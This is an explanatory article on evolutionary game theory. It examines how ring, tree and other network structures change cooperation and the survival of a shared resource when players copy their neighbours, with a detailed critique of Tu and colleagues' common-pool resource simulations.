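# How network structure affects cooperation and shared resources when players copy their neighbours

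## What are the game, the network and the copying rule?

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviours spread through a population when the more successful ones are more likely to be inherited or copied. It began in biology, where success means having offspring, which inherit their parents' behaviour. Economists, social scientists and physicists then applied the same mathematics to people who copy what seems to work for others. In the first models, every player was equally likely to meet every other. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also put players on networks, where each interacts with only a few neighbours, and the shape of the network often changes which behaviour becomes most common.

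Most of this research is about cooperation. A cooperator gives something up or shows restraint for the good of others, and a defector does not. Copying seems likely to spread defection, because defectors give up nothing and so tend to look more successful. Sparse networks, such as rings and trees, help cooperators in some models and hurt them in others. To understand why, we need to know what such a model contains: a game that sets what players earn, a network that sets who deals with whom, and a rule for copying.

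### One payoff table, three games

In each game here, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the earnings of the player on the left.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R | S |
| **Player defects** | T | P |

R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, T the temptation to defect, and S the "sucker's payoff" of a cooperator whose partner defects. The names fit the best-known case, the prisoner's dilemma, for which the mathematician Albert Tucker invented a story in 1950. Szabó and Fáth retell it in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a long review of the field. The police hold two burglars separately and offer each the same deal. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets three years. If both stay silent, each gets one year, and if both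 confess, each gets two. Each burglar does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent. The payoffs in the table are therefore ordered T > R > P > S.

The simplest prisoner's dilemma is the donation game. A cooperator bears a cost c to give the partner a larger benefit b; a defector does neither. Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, write the payoffs as R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. A player who switches from cooperation to defection gains c whether the partner cooperates or defects, because T − R = P − S = c. This gain does not depend on how common cooperators are, which makes the donation game much easier to analyse than related games.

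Swapping the last two payoffs in the order, so that T > R > S > P, gives the snowdrift game. A snowdrift blocks the road for two drivers. If at least one of them shovels, both get home, which is worth b to each. The work costs c, which they split if both shovel. That gives R = b − c/2, S = b − c, T = b and P = 0. With b = 3 and c = 2, the payoffs are R = 2, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 0. Shovelling alone is still better than staying stuck, so each driver's best choice is the opposite of what the other does.

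In a coordination game, each player does best by matching the other, so R > T and P > S. The usual example is the stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Szabó and Fáth give it the payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 1, where cooperating means hunting the stag.

The three games end differently when everyone meets everyone. Let x be the share of cooperators. In the donation game a defector always earns more, so copying the higher earner leads to universal defection. In the snowdrift game with the numbers above, a cooperator earns 1 + x on average and a defector 3x. Cooperators do better when they make up less than half the population and worse when they make up more, so the population settles at an even mix. In the stag hunt a cooperator earns 3x and a defector 1 + x, so everyone ends up hunting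 stag if x starts above one half and hare if it starts below. *Social Dilemmas* (Hauert, 2005) describes the same coexistence and threshold outcomes for versions with larger groups.

### Networks of twenty players

A network consists of nodes, which here are the players, and the links between them. A player's degree is its number of neighbours. Connectivity is the number of links present divided by the number possible. *The emergence of cooperation from shared goals in the Systemic Sustainability Game* (Tu, D'Odorico and colleagues, 2021) studies people and simulated players who harvest one common resource in groups of twenty. A group of that size has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 possible links.

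| Network of 20 players | Links | Connectivity | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 190 | 1 | 19 |
| Ring | 20 | 0.105 | 2 |
| Tree | 19 | 0.100 | 1.9 on average |

A network is regular if all its nodes have the same degree, written k. With twenty players, the complete network, which links every two players, is regular with k = 19. The ring, a closed chain, is regular with k = 2. A tree is a connected network without closed loops, and it always has one link fewer than it has nodes. Trees vary in shape. A star, with one player in the middle linked to the nineteen others, is a tree, and so is a ring with one link missing. A tree of twenty players cannot be regular, because its end nodes have one neighbour and its other nodes have more. Theorists who speak of trees often mean the Bethe lattice, an infinite tree in which every node has k neighbours.

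Connectivity falls as the population grows if each player keeps the same number of neighbours. A ring of 200 players has 200 of 19,900 possible links, a connectivity of 0.01, although every player still has two neighbours. Tu and colleagues label their rings (which their captions call chains) and trees 0.1 at both sizes, which cannot be right for 200 players under the definition above. Degree is the safer guide to how sparse a network is from a player's point of view.

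Small-world networks combine tight local groups with short paths between any two nodes. The standard method, by Watts and Strogatz, starts from a ring in which each player is linked to its nearest and next-nearest neighbours, then moves one end of a small share of the links to randomly chosen players. In a large network, moving little more than one link in a hundred is enough to make typical paths short. Scale-free networks have a few hubs with very many links, while most nodes have few. The Barabási-Albert method adds nodes one at a time and links each preferentially to nodes that already have many links. If each new node brings only one link and the network grows from a single linked pair, the result is both scale-free and a tree.

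The word "clustering" has two senses in this literature. A network's clustering coefficient measures how often a player's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, and it is zero on the plain ring and on any tree. A cluster of cooperators is a group of connected players who all cooperate. Such clusters can form even on a ring, as unbroken runs of cooperators.

### One step of copying

The main copying rule here is pairwise comparison. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, proposed the version below because an older rule, the Moran process, requires information about the payoffs of the whole population, and they wanted one that works with local information. On a network, one step goes like this:

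1. Pick a player i at random.
2. Pick one of i's neighbours, j, at random.
3. Let i take over j's strategy with probability p = 1/2 + (w/2) × (π_j − π_i)/Δ.

Here π_i and π_j are the payoffs of the two players, and Δ is the largest payoff difference possible in the game, which keeps p between 0 and 1. The selection pressure w sets how strongly payoffs bias the choice. At w = 0, the player copies with probability 1/2 regardless of payoffs. Traulsen and colleagues let w go up to 1, and Tu and colleagues extend the range down to −1. When w is negative, a player is more likely to copy a lower earner than a higher one.

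In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, played in a large population where everyone meets everyone, a defector's average payoff exceeds a cooperator's by 1, and Δ is b + c = 4. With w = 1, a cooperator who looks at a defector switches with probability 0.625, and a defector who looks at a cooperator switches with probability 0.375. So even at full selection pressure, players often copy someone who earns less. With w = −1, the two probabilities swap.

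If i and j share a strategy, copying has no effect, whatever its probability. A player can change strategy only by copying across a mixed link, which joins a cooperator and a defector.

Some researchers replace the straight line in step 3 with an S-shaped curve. Hauert and Szabó set the probability at 1/(1 + exp(−(π_j − π_i)/κ)), where κ is the amount of noise. When payoff differences are small compared with κ, the curve is again nearly a straight line through one half.

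### From the rule to the replicator equation

On a complete network it is easy to average over many such steps. In a large population the chance that i is a defector and j a cooperator is x(1 − x), and the chance of the reverse is the same. Cooperators therefore gain a member with probability x(1 − x)p⁺ and lose one with probability x(1 − x)p⁻, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the copying probabilities in the two directions. Subtract one from the other and the halves cancel, which leaves x(1 − x) times w(π_C − π_D)/Δ, with π_C and π_D for the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. Now count N steps, one per player on average, as a unit of time and let N grow. The random fluctuations fade in proportion to 1/√N, and what remains is

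dx/dt = (w/Δ) x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D).

This is the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage. Traulsen and colleagues derived it this way and compared it with simulations of a prisoner's dilemma, where the average run's deviation from the equation shrank as 1/N. For the donation game, the equation becomes dx/dt = −w × c/(b + c) × x(1 − x). With the values in their simulations, b = 1, c = 0.5 and w = 0.9, defectors take about seven units of time to grow from a tenth of the population to half.

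This calculation is a mean-field approximation, meaning that it treats all players as equally likely to meet. It breaks down when players look only at neighbours, because x alone no longer determines how often a change is possible. Suppose ten of twenty players cooperate. On a complete network there are always 10 × 10 = 100 mixed links, and a random comparison falls on one of them with probability 10/19, a little over half. On a ring, if the ten cooperators sit in a single block, there are only two mixed links and the probability is one in ten. If they alternate with defectors, every link is mixed and the probability is one.

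Copying itself pushes the population towards blocks, because a player who copies a neighbour becomes like that neighbour. In *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, Ohtsuki and Nowak calculate this effect for large regular networks under weak selection, where payoffs only slightly influence copying. They use a pair approximation, which tracks the states of linked pairs and ignores correlations over longer distances. They find that a neighbour shares a player's strategy by common descent with probability 1/(k − 1) and is otherwise like a random member of the population. With k = 4 and half the population cooperating, two thirds of a cooperator's neighbours are cooperators. At k = 2 the formula would make every neighbour a copy and leave no mixed links, so it cannot be used for rings. Ohtsuki and Nowak restrict it to k above 2, and *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games*, which uses the same method, also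 excludes rings.

If payoffs also come from interactions with neighbours, two cooperators in different places may have different payoffs, and a single π_C no longer describes both. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* derives a replacement for the replicator equation under weak selection, in which a strategy's growth depends on how its players' payoffs compare with those of players one step away, instead of with the population average. According to Hauert, local copying leads back to the ordinary equation when populations are infinite and neighbourhoods are large, but each player on a ring has only two neighbours.

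### Other copying rules

Three more rules turn up often. In all of them a player's fitness is a fixed baseline plus a contribution from its payoff.

- **Birth-death:** a player chosen from the whole population in proportion to fitness produces a copy of itself, which replaces a random neighbour.
- **Death-birth:** a random player dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to fitness.
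- **Imitation:** a random player keeps its own strategy or takes a neighbour's, with chances proportional to fitness.

*Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* also interprets death-birth as social learning, in which a player doesn't die but decides to revise its strategy and chooses among its neighbours' strategies according to how successful those neighbours are. Although these rules look similar, cooperators can win under one and lose under another.

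### Earning and comparing

A link between two players can mean that they earn payoffs from each other, or that they look at each other when they consider changing strategy. *Evolutionary graph theory*, by Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak, gives each role its own network, called the interaction graph and the replacement graph. Plainer names are "earning network" and "comparing network". Most models of two-player games use one network for both roles, so the difference is easy to miss.

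A player's payoff depends heavily on its position in the network. In one example, a ring of twenty players has ten cooperators in a block, and the rest are defectors. Each player first plays the donation game with only its two neighbours, with b = 3 and c = 1. A cooperator inside the block receives 3 twice and gives up 1 twice, so it earns 4. A cooperator at the edge of the block earns 1, the defector next to it earns 3, and a defector further away earns nothing. The cooperators inside the block therefore earn the most.

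If everyone instead earns from everyone, and the ring only determines who compares payoffs with whom, every cooperator earns an average of 0.42 per encounter and every defector 1.58, wherever they sit. The ring still affects how often cooperators and defectors compare themselves, but seating cooperators together cannot raise their payoffs, because those payoffs do not depend on who sits beside them.

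Models of a shared resource are of this second kind because all players harvest from one pool. In Tu and colleagues' model, a player's payoff depends only on the state of the resource and the player's own harvesting rate. The network is used only to pick the neighbour for the comparison. *Impact of resource availability and conformity effect on sustainability of common-pool resources* (2023) uses its networks in the same way.

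In an intermediate case, each player on a ring hosts a group game for itself and its two neighbours, so everyone plays with four others but compares with two. *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* notes that players in group games on networks generally copy from fewer people than they play with. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) treats the two networks in general. It requires the comparing network, but not the earning network, to be connected, so that the players form one population.

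Where players earn from their neighbours, a model must also specify whether each player's payoff is the sum over all neighbours or the average per neighbour. This choice matters when players have different numbers of neighbours, as on a scale-free network or a tree, but not on a ring or a complete network, where everyone has the same number. Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci, in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, show that with summed payoffs, adding the same constant to R, S, T and P changes who copies whom, because players with more links collect the constant more often. With average payoffs, the constant does not affect copying.

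The overlap between the two networks also affects whom a player earns from. Neighbours become alike only through copying. On the large random networks that Ohtsuki and colleagues analyse, a partner with whom a player earns but never compares is therefore no more likely to be a cooperator than anyone else in the population. Cooperators on these networks can earn more than their share from one another only along links used for both earning and comparing.

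## What happens when networked players draw on one shared resource?

When everyone harvests from one pool, cooperators gain nothing from being neighbours, but Tu and colleagues found that ring and tree networks still change how many players cooperate and how much of the resource survives. The sign of the selection pressure w determines whether these changes are for the better. *Nature Sustainability* later published a version of their paper, as the University of Padua reported in *The importance of cooperation for the sustainability of common resources* (2022).

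### A stock that grows and shrinks

The model tracks two quantities, the stock R of the resource and the share x of players who cooperate. R ranges from 0, when nothing is left, to 1, the most the environment can hold. Without harvesting, the stock grows logistically at rate TR(1 − R), where T sets the speed. Growth is fastest at R = 1/2 and slow both near R = 1 and near R = 0, where little is left to reproduce.

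Each cooperator removes a fixed fraction e_C of the stock per unit of time, and each defector removes a larger fraction e_D, so everyone catches less when the stock is low. Logistic growth with a harvest proportional to the stock is the Gordon-Schaefer model, a fishery model from the mid-twentieth century. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (Li, Liu and Tu, 2026) treats this model as the starting point of the field.

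Tu and colleagues rescale the harvest rates by the number of players and the growth rate, so that ê_C = Ne_C/T and ê_D = Ne_D/T. If everyone harvests at a rescaled rate above 1, the group removes the stock faster than it can grow back at any level. If everyone stays below 1, some of it survives. The model puts ê_C below 1 and ê_D above it. The stock then follows the equation

dR/dt = TR[1 − R − xê_C − (1 − x)ê_D].

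The network simulations use ê_C = 0.7, ê_D = 1.1 and T = 2, so with twenty players, a cooperator takes 7% of the current stock per unit of time and a defector takes 11%.

So at any moment a defector earns 57% more than a cooperator, but over a long game a group of cooperators does far better than a group of defectors. If the stock starts at 0.5 and the game lasts 40 units of time, twenty cooperators collect about 0.86 each, while twenty defectors collect about 0.10 each, nearly all of it early on. The group of defectors collects more only in games shorter than about two units of time.

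### How the stock enters the copying rule

Players copy by pairwise comparison. A player's payoff is R times the player's harvest rate, so a defector earns R(e_D − e_C) more than a cooperator. The largest possible difference, at R = 1, is e_D − e_C. Dividing one by the other cancels the harvest rates and leaves just R. The copying probabilities are therefore very simple:

- A defector who looks at a cooperator switches with probability 1/2 − wR/2.
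- A cooperator who looks at a defector switches with probability 1/2 + wR/2.

At w = 1, the two probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75 when R = 0.5, and 0.45 and 0.55 when R = 0.1. When the resource is gone, nobody earns anything and both probabilities are one half. Players still copy one another, but neither strategy has an advantage.

On a complete network, the same averaging as before gives the mean-field equation

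dx/dt = −wRx(1 − x).

This is the replicator equation again, except that the speed of change now depends on the stock, R. The two equations have to be solved together because x determines how R changes and R determines how fast x changes.

### What a negative w stands for

In this game the lower earner is always a cooperator, so a negative w, which makes players tend to copy lower earners, favours cooperation. Taken literally, this is odd behaviour. At w = −1 and R = 0.3, a defector who looks at a cooperator switches to cooperating with probability 0.65, even though the cooperator earns 36% less.

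Tu and colleagues justify it by asking which w, allowed to vary over time, a planner would choose to maximise the group's total harvest by the end of the game. If players look only one unit of time ahead and repeat the calculation at every step, the resource soon collapses, just as it does with a fixed positive w. In a long game, the best w is negative until everyone cooperates, then zero until just before the end, when it jumps to 1 because there is no time left for the damage to matter. In games of intermediate length, the best w starts at −1 and switches to 1 earlier, which runs the stock down without destroying it. In *Collective action and cooperation among users of common-pool resources*, D'Odorico draws a similar contrast for the human players in the research group's experiments, describing them as greedy "over short durations" and more cooperative over longer ones.

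A negative w is thus only a rough label for long-term thinking, because the simulated players don't forecast the stock or plan ahead. The push towards cooperation is also proportional to R, so it is strongest when the resource is plentiful and fades as the resource runs out, whereas a far-sighted harvester would presumably be most careful when little is left.

*Impact of resource availability and conformity effect on sustainability of common-pool resources* renames w the "greed parameter" and adds a version that deals with part of this problem. In this version, w = 2R − 1, so players lean towards defection when more than half the stock is left and towards cooperation when less than half is left. But the bias in copying is still w times R, so it favours cooperation most strongly at R = 0.25 and weakens below that.

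### How many cooperators the resource needs

Suppose for a moment that the share of cooperators stays fixed. If any stock survives, it settles where growth balances the harvest, at R = 1 − xê_C − (1 − x)ê_D. With harvest rates of 0.7 and 1.1, this becomes

R = 0.4x − 0.1.

The resource survives only if more than a quarter of the players cooperate (x > 0.25). In general, the threshold is (ê_D − 1)/(ê_D − ê_C). The stock settles at 0.1 if half the players cooperate and at 0.3 if they all do. Even 0.3 is depleted by the standards of fishery economics, because a logistic stock sustains its largest harvest at R = 0.5, as Li and colleagues explain. Cooperators in this model harvest less than defectors, but still more than would be best for the group.

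Twenty players who each took account of the lasting effect of their own harvest could reach a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. With seven cooperators, the stock settles at 0.04. A cooperator who switched to defection would earn 0.0022 per unit of time instead of 0.0028, and a defector who switched to cooperation would earn 0.0042 instead of 0.0044, so nobody gains by switching. Tu and colleagues place this equilibrium at the smallest number of cooperators that keeps the stock alive, which would be six here, but with six cooperators a defector would gain by switching to cooperation. Players who copy the higher earner cannot find this equilibrium, because they compare catches at a single moment and ignore what a switch does to the stock.

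Once x can change too, the outcome depends on w.

**When w is positive,** the resource always runs out in the mean-field equations. Defectors spread as long as any stock remains, which eventually takes x below 0.25. Some cooperators survive because the bias in copying shrinks with the stock, so x settles between zero and that threshold. In the solution for w = 1 that starts at R = 0.5 and x = 0.5, cooperators fall below a quarter of the players after about six units of time. By time 40 the stock is below 0.003, but about 15% of the players still cooperate. If x then changed slightly, it would stay at its new value, which is why Tu and colleagues call the depleted state neutrally stable.

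When w is negative, the population can reach full cooperation with the stock at 0.3. From the same start, with w = −1, 90% of the players cooperate after about nine units of time, and nearly all of them do by time 40.

Tu and colleagues originally described this as the only stable outcome for negative w. *Impact of resource availability and conformity effect on sustainability of common-pool resources* corrects this, showing that the resource can also collapse if too few players cooperate at the start, because copying loses its bias before cooperation has time to spread. *Coevolution of Resource and Strategies in Common-Pool Resource Dilemmas* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) finds the same two outcomes under three different copying rules.

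Survival is guaranteed whatever the initial stock if more than a quarter of players cooperate at the start, but a smaller share can be enough. With T = 2, w = −1 and an initial stock of 0.5, the equations allow recovery from any starting share above about 7%. All the network simulations began with half the players cooperating, so their mean-field benchmark for negative w is full cooperation.

When w = 0, the mean-field share of cooperators stays at its initial value, so the fixed-x formula above gives the outcome. A population that starts with half its members cooperating keeps a stock of 0.1.

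### Rings and trees against the other networks

To test the effect of network structure, Tu and colleagues simulated the players one by one. After each copying step, the stock moves forward by 1/N of a unit of time, so each player gets about 40 chances to reconsider over the full 40 units. The simulations covered seven settings: a complete network, a ring, a tree, and scale-free and small-world networks, each at stated connectivities of 0.1 and 0.2. They ran all seven with 20 and 200 players, at w = 1 and w = −1, and compared the average of many runs with the mean-field curve.

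Compared with the mean-field prediction, rings and trees ended with more cooperators and a larger stock at w = 1, but fewer cooperators at w = −1. Sparse networks thus reduced the share of players using whichever strategy w favoured, apparently because players with the same strategy end up next to each other and have fewer occasions to change. The text gives no figures for the size of either effect.

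With 20 players, single runs can stray far from the mean field by chance, although the averages stay fairly close to it on every network. The random term in the equation for x is at most 1/(2√N), which is 0.11 for 20 players and 0.035 for 200.

After the stock collapses, players keep copying each other without favouring either strategy, so a small group of twenty can drift all the way to universal cooperation or universal defection. If it reaches universal cooperation, the resource recovers, because R in this model comes close to zero but never reaches it. An average of 15% cooperators could therefore combine runs that ended in universal cooperation with runs that ended in universal defection.

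The pattern is clearer with 200 players. The average nearly matched the mean-field prediction on the complete, scale-free and small-world networks, and differed noticeably only on the ring and the tree. Tu and colleagues take this as confirmation that connectivity is fundamental to how much cooperation remains.

They also describe the result at w = 1 as a higher steady state, which is harder to accept. As long as any stock remains, defectors have the advantage across every mixed link, so cooperation should keep falling on average until the players exhaust the resource or no mixed links are left. On a ring of 200 players, that can take much longer than 40 units of time. The extra stock at the end of the simulation may therefore mean only that the collapse is delayed.

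### Density or shape?

The networks in the 200-player comparison differ in density as well as shape, so shape alone may not explain why scale-free and small-world networks seem to behave like complete ones while rings and trees don't. The captions give a connectivity of 0.1, which is ten times too high for rings and trees of 200 players. A scale-free or small-world network of that size can have a connectivity of 0.1, but only with about 1,990 links, compared with 200 on the ring.

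| Network | Stated connectivity | Average degree, 20 players | Average degree, 200 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 19 | 199 |
| Ring | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tree | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.99 |
| Scale-free or small-world | 0.1 | about 2 | about 20 |
| Scale-free or small-world | 0.2 | about 4 | about 40 |

If the scale-free and small-world networks are labelled correctly, their players have on average ten or twenty times as many neighbours as players on the ring. That alone could explain why these networks match the mean field. With 20 neighbours per player (k = 20), Ohtsuki and Nowak's 1/(k − 1) formula gives about 5%, so a neighbour differs little from a random member of the population. The formula is only a rough guide to networks with hubs, but it gives no reason to expect a visible network effect at that density, whatever the network's shape.

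The 20-player simulations come closer to a fair test of shape, because the ring, the tree and the sparser scale-free and small-world networks all have about 19 or 20 links. At that density, however, the shapes are hardly distinct. A connected scale-free network with 19 links among 20 players is itself a tree, so two of the seven settings are trees. A small-world network with only two neighbours per player starts as a ring before a few links are moved, so it lacks the tight groups of mutual neighbours that normally define a small world. With so few players, random variation also obscures any remaining differences. The large simulations are much less noisy, but their density varies along with their shape.

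Alternatively, the label 0.1 may be wrong for the other large networks too, as it is for the large rings and trees. Tu and colleagues may have reused the captions from the smaller simulations and kept the number of links per player the same. In that case, players in the large scale-free and small-world networks had only two or four neighbours each, yet the results still matched the mean field, so shape would matter a great deal. The code they posted online should settle this.

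An easy, direct test would be to link each player in a ring of 200 to the ten nearest on either side, which gives 20 neighbours and a connectivity of 0.1. If this ring matched the mean field, the original ring's effect would probably be due to its low density. Another test would be to build a scale-free network of 200 players with one link per new player, which is as sparse as the tree in the original comparison.

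### Later models from the group

The group's later papers on the same equations do not include such a test. *Impact of resource availability and conformity effect on sustainability of common-pool resources* compares only scale-free and small-world networks with the mean field, finds that they agree, and concludes that its results depend little on the type of network. The comparison includes no rings, trees or other very sparse networks, so that conclusion covers only the cases where the earlier paper also found no effect. Tu, Chen and colleagues use only the mean-field equations and leave simulations of individual players to future work.

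In *Modelling co-evolution of resource feedback and social network dynamics in human-environmental systems*, Saeedian, Tu and colleagues (2024) separate the effects of network density and network type. They vary the average degree within a given type and compare random, scale-free and small-world networks. The resource ran out on networks below a critical average degree and survived above it. The critical degree was higher on scale-free networks, so they conclude that hubs promote depletion.

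Their players do not copy higher earners, though. Every link is either friendly or hostile, and a linked pair is at ease if they are friends with the same strategy or enemies with different strategies. The simulation repeatedly picks a link at random. If the pair is not at ease, one of the players changes strategy or, in some versions, the link switches between friendly and hostile. Players are more likely to switch to cooperation when the resource is scarce.

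Once every pair is at ease, the players stop responding to the resource, even if it is disappearing. This soon happens in populations below the critical degree, but above it conflicts persist and players keep adjusting to the state of the resource.

A frozen population can exhaust the resource even if most of its members cooperate. At the harvest rates Saeedian and colleagues mostly use, 0.9 and 1.9, 90% of players must cooperate for the resource to survive, according to the threshold formula above. In their model, too, the resource would survive without a network if every player responded to the stock. Their result therefore resembles the case of w = −1, in which sparse networks hinder a process that would otherwise save the resource. They have no case comparable to w = 1, so their result cannot show whether low density alone would also slow a decline.

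Hubs can also matter if players use the network to guess what others will do. Schrama, Tilman and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Majority illusion drives the spontaneous emergence of alternative states*, simulated players on scale-free networks who forecast their neighbours' harvesting and the state of the resource. Because so many players see the hubs, they can mistake the hubs' behaviour for that of the majority. In one set of 100 runs that differed only in chance events and the exact placement of links, about 35 ended with less of the resource than fully informed players would have left, and about 65 ended with more.

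## Why do rings and trees help cooperators in one case and hurt them in the other?

Tu and colleagues report the reversal but leave its explanation to future work, though one can be worked out from their copying rule. Players on a ring soon have neighbours who mostly share their strategy, and copying a neighbour with the same strategy changes nothing. Selection therefore works slowly on a ring, which helps cooperators at w = 1, when copying favours defection, and hurts them at w = −1, when it favours cooperation.

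### Only mixed links matter

Consider a regular network of N players, and let m be the fraction of its links that are mixed. Since all players have the same number of neighbours, every link comes up equally often when players compare, in either direction. The two players therefore differ with probability m. In half of these cases the player who may switch is a defector, and in the other half a cooperator. So in each step:

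- the number of cooperators rises by one with probability (m/2)(1/2 − wR/2);
- it falls by one with probability (m/2)(1/2 + wR/2).

The difference is −wR × m/2. With N players and N steps per unit of time, the share of cooperators changes on average at the rate

dx/dt = −wR × m/2.

Tu and colleagues give the equation only for a complete network. In a large population, m is then 2x(1 − x), and substituting this value gives their mean-field equation. On any other regular network, only m differs. Since m cannot be negative, the network can change the speed but not the direction of selection at a given stock.

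With ten cooperators among twenty players, R = 0.5 and w = 1, a complete network loses about 2.6 cooperators per unit of time. A ring loses 0.5 if the cooperators are all in one block, but 5 if they alternate with defectors. Rings therefore lose cooperators slowly only once players with the same strategy have ended up side by side.

Antal, Redner and Sood, in *Evolutionary dynamics on degree-heterogeneous graphs*, study a model in which one type has a fixed advantage over the other. On regular networks, the number of mixed links multiplies both the selection term and the chance term in their equations, so changing the network acts like changing the speed of evolution. In the resource game, the stock grows and shrinks at its own pace however slowly players copy, so a difference in that speed alone can change the outcome.

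### Why mixed links disappear on a ring

Cooperators and defectors on a ring form alternating clusters, with a mixed link at every boundary. A player inside a cluster cannot change because both its neighbours share its strategy. A player at the edge can copy the neighbour across the boundary, which moves the boundary by one place. When the last player in a cluster switches, the cluster's two boundaries disappear. No step can create a new boundary, so the number of mixed links never rises.

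With more neighbours, copying can also create mixed links. If a player has four neighbours and copies the only one with a different strategy, it then differs from the other three, so one mixed link becomes three.

For a ring without selection, there is an exact formula. The lecture notes *Nonequilibrium Dynamics in Low Dimensional Systems* derive it for a chain of tiny magnets that point up or down and align with their neighbours. The mathematics is the same as for players who always copy the neighbour they look at. At w = 0, players in the resource game copy only half the time, so everything takes twice as long. If each player starts as a cooperator or a defector with equal probability, the average fraction of mixed links is

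m(t) = ½ e^(−t) [I₀(t) + I₁(t)],

where I₀ and I₁ are modified Bessel functions, which most mathematical software can evaluate. After a while this is close to 1/√(2πt), so halving the number of mixed links takes four times as long.

On a complete network, mixed links disappear only as chance brings the whole population closer to one strategy. *Analytical Solution of the Voter Model on Disordered Networks* (Vazquez and Eguíluz, 2008) shows that the average number of mixed links falls exponentially, over a time proportional to the number of players. The table gives the average fraction of mixed links without selection, at the copying speed of the resource game.

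| Time | Ring, 20 or 200 players | Complete, 20 players | Complete, 200 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.41 |

With 20 players, the complete network and the ring have about the same fraction of mixed links by the end, but with 200 players the complete network's fraction is still more than six times the ring's. This probably helps to explain why Tu and colleagues saw the effect of the network more clearly in their larger simulations.

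Between these extremes, Vazquez and Eguíluz use a pair approximation for random networks. If players have more than two neighbours on average, the mixed fraction soon settles at a plateau. For a given share of cooperators, the plateau is (μ − 2)/(μ − 1) times the value on a complete network, where μ is the average degree. This ratio is one half for an average of three neighbours, two thirds for four and 95% for twenty. In their simulations of 10,000 players, the fraction fluctuated around the predicted values.

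With two neighbours or fewer, the plateau is zero. The approximation correctly predicts that mixed links on a ring die out, but it predicts an exponential decline, which is much faster than the exact rate of 1/√t.

### The resource game on a ring

To see what the loss of mixed links does to the resource, we can put the ring's m into the equations for x and R. The formula above holds only without selection, so this requires an approximation. A simple one is to multiply the mean-field rate of change by the fraction of mixed links that a ring would have kept without selection, relative to the start:

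dx/dt = −wR x(1 − x) × e^(−t) [I₀(t) + I₁(t)].

This ignores the effect of selection on how quickly clusters merge. The equation for the stock stays the same. Starting from R = 0.5 and x = 0.5, with the harvest and growth rates that Tu and colleagues used, a large population reaches roughly these values at time 40:

| | Cooperators | Stock R |
|---|---|---|
| w = 1, complete network | 15% | 0.0025 |
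| w = 1, ring | 28% | 0.022 |
| w = −1, complete network | almost 100% | 0.30 |
| w = −1, ring | 89% | 0.25 |

The signs match the simulations in both cases. For w = 1, a cruder version that keeps m at its value for an even split, even after cooperators become a minority, gives 27% cooperators and a stock of 0.019. The approximation therefore matters little there, but these figures are estimates, not simulation results.

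At w = 1, the two networks start with the same number of mixed links, and the stock is falling on both. At about time 6, the share of cooperators on the complete network drops below the quarter that the resource needs, and by time 40 the stock there is shrinking by about 8% per unit of time. On the ring, 34% of players still cooperate at time 6. By the time the remaining clusters have had many chances to shrink, the stock is low and copying has lost most of its bias. At time 40, more than a quarter of players on the ring still cooperate, and the stock is shrinking by only about 2% per unit of time.

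By the same calculation, if the large scale-free and small-world networks had twenty neighbours per player, selection would run at about 95% of its mean-field speed, too small a difference to notice. With only four neighbours per player, it would run at about two thirds of its mean-field speed. There would then be 19% cooperators at time 40 instead of 15%, and a stock of 0.0075 instead of 0.0025. Gaps this small could look like agreement on a graph that runs from 0 to 1. So even if the connectivity labels are wrong, the match with the mean field is not strong evidence that shape matters. The estimate is for random networks, though, and the tight local groups in a small-world network would probably slow selection further.

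### A steady state or a slow decline?

The higher stock that Tu and colleagues report at w = 1 is unlikely to be a steady state. Under the equation for x, a mixed population cannot be at rest while the resource survives, because any connected network with both strategies has at least one link between a cooperator and a defector.

The simulations stopped at time 40, when a slow decline could easily look like a steady state. In the ring calculation, cooperators fall from 28.7% to 28.0% of the players between times 30 and 40, and the stock falls from 0.028 to 0.022, so both curves would look nearly flat on a graph. But the cooperators' share keeps falling and eventually drops below the quarter that the resource needs. This happens at around time 100 in the cruder version of the calculation, and later in the other version.

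However, some of the extra cooperation may be permanent. Once the stock is gone, copying favours neither strategy, so the average share of cooperators stops changing. On a large complete network, it stays at about 14%. On a ring, cooperators decline so slowly that the resource should run out when their share is only a little below 25%. The ring could therefore have a higher steady level of cooperation, though not of the resource.

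The averages could also reflect a mix of outcomes, because some runs of a small population can drift to universal cooperation and a stock of 0.3. If a fraction p of runs ended this way and the rest ended in universal defection, the average share of cooperators would be p and the average stock 0.3p. With 28% cooperators on average, this mix would give an average stock of 0.084, about four times the 0.022 in the ring calculation. Looking at individual runs would be a more direct way to distinguish a mix of outcomes from a slow decline. In a mix, some runs would have a stock of 0.3 and the others a stock near zero, while in a slow decline most runs would have a small but positive stock.

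Lucky runs are an unlikely explanation at time 40 for a ring of 200 players. Without selection, about 12 or 13 of its links (6%) would still be mixed, so most runs would be far from uniform. With 20 players, the average would be between one and two mixed links. A ring always has an even number of mixed links, so at least a third of runs would have none. The flat end of the average curve may therefore mean different things at the two population sizes.

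### When copying favours cooperation

With w = −1, only the sign of dx/dt changes. Cooperators spread across mixed links, which soon become scarce on a ring. In the ring calculation, cooperators take more than forty units of time to reach 90%, compared with about nine on the complete network. Small groups of defectors persist inside long stretches of cooperators because only the players at the edges of each group have a cooperating neighbour to copy.

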